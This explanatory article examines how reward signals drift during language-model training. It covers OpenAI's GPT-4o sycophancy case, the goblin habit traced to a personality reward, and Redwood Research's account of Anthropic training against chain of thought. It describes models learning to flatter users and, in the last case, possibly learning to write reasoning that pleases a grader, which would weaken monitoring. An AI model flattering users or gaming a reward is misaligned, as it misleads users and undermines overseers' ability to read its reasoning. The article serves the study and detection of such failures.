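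Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the users' positive response over the testers' unease.

The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because the two shared a source of error. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. If users tend to rate agreement highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that uses the same kind of rating. The testers' impressions were more independent but much harder to measure.

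OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the longer account, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. These were plans at the time and are not evidence that the changes worked.

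### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less harmful habit to a specific reward. Its models had started to mention goblins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **November 2025:** Users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers did not seem alarming at the time.
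- **Early 2026:** After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions.
- **March 2026:** OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward responsible from training and filtered creature words out of training data.
- **April 2026:** Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the habit again. The model had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

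The public explanation came on 29 April, the day after Wired reported the instruction, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

The figures for the Nerdy personality imply that its responses mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. According to the reading of OpenAI's chart in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions within this personality rose by 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The personality's instructions to use playful language explained some of the difference but not why mentions were increasing.

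To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare responses from reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the rewards of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of responses to the same task that did not:

uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one.

Comparing responses to the same task matters because some tasks lead to both mentions of goblins and high rewards. A request for a fantasy story, for example, might prompt mentions of goblins and also be easy to answer well. A comparison across all tasks could then show a positive uplift even if the reward didn't favour creature words.

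The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The company doesn't give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21, since no smaller number produces this percentage. If positive and negative results were equally likely and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely by chance. However, OpenAI singled out this reward after examining several, which makes it somewhat easier to find such a result by chance.

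The comparison does not prove that the word itself raised the reward. Playful answers may use the word more often, and the reward may favour playfulness in general. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the same answer would distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters less for predicting what training will encourage, because the policy learns to use the word more often in either case.

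### Why the averages looked normal

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that cause a sudden drop in an evaluation or a spike in a training metric. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a goblin and earns 0.5 more reward because of it, which raises the average reward by 0.0005. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 responses varies by about 0.01 by chance, so the increase is too small to notice. But the policy learns from differences between individual responses, so the extra 0.5 can affect it every time the word appears.

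Counting words would have easily detected the change. If 100 in a million responses contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1, a 175% rise would bring the number to 275, far more than chance could explain. Deciding which changes matter is harder, because the frequencies of thousands of words change between models for harmless reasons. OpenAI knew of the 175% rise in November but found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4.

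The reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy instructions, but by then mentions had increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI had also reused some of the models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained goblins or gremlins, so OpenAI had to clean the data as well as remove the reward.

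### Shifted inputs or an existing bias

In the goblin case, the reward was probably biased before the habit became common. Training then produced more of the responses that the reward overrated, which changed the mix of inputs it scored. A covariate shift detector might have flagged the new mix, but the bias could probably have been found before the mix changed. A developer can check whether the bias came first by repeating the paired comparison on responses from before training. If the uplift is already positive, the bias was there from the start. If it appears only in later responses, the reward has become unreliable on new kinds of input. OpenAI doesn't report its results by training stage, so the published figures don't show which happened.

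The GPT-4o update was different because OpenAI changed the oversight signal itself. Users probably already preferred agreement, but this preference began to influence training more strongly when the company added user ratings to the reward. The same flattering answer could then get a higher combined reward than before. This fits the definition of supervision drift, even though the change was deliberate. Scoring a fixed set of honest and flattering answers with both versions of the reward could have revealed the difference before training.

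A third case involved a direct change in the labeller's inputs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error in the training of three Claude models. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, the reward function received the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic had meant to exclude it. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what the labeller scores highly, which would make its reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

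Redwood Research estimates that a person who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. But a separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode, and a 95% chance would require at least about 30,000 episodes. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes the reasoning in random episodes, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes.

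### What self-reported cases leave out

Companies can report only the shifts that they notice, and they choose which of those to publish. The goblins were unusually easy to notice because the word is rare, memorable and easy to search for. A reward that slightly favours overconfident answers is harder to notice because it produces no distinctive word. The published cases therefore can't show how many shifts went unnoticed, or what share of training runs had one. Meta used its judges for more than a year before an audit showed that some of them were useless, so a long period without a reported problem is weak evidence that a labeller works.

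Readers also can't calculate false-alarm rates from these reports, because the companies don't publish how many suspicious signals they investigated and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI gives a single example of a harmless signal. Its search for other overused creatures also turned up frogs, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

The accounts also do not isolate causes as a controlled experiment would. OpenAI did not publish results from a GPT-4o training run without the user ratings, or from a GPT-5.4 run without the Nerdy reward. It calls its explanation of the GPT-4o failure an early assessment.

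The cases give little information about lead time. Netflix had no drift event to time. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release, but the company acted only afterward. The first measurement of the goblin problem came after GPT-5.1 had launched, too late for that model. That measurement could still have been an early warning for GPT-5.5 if OpenAI had looked for the cause before that model's training began.
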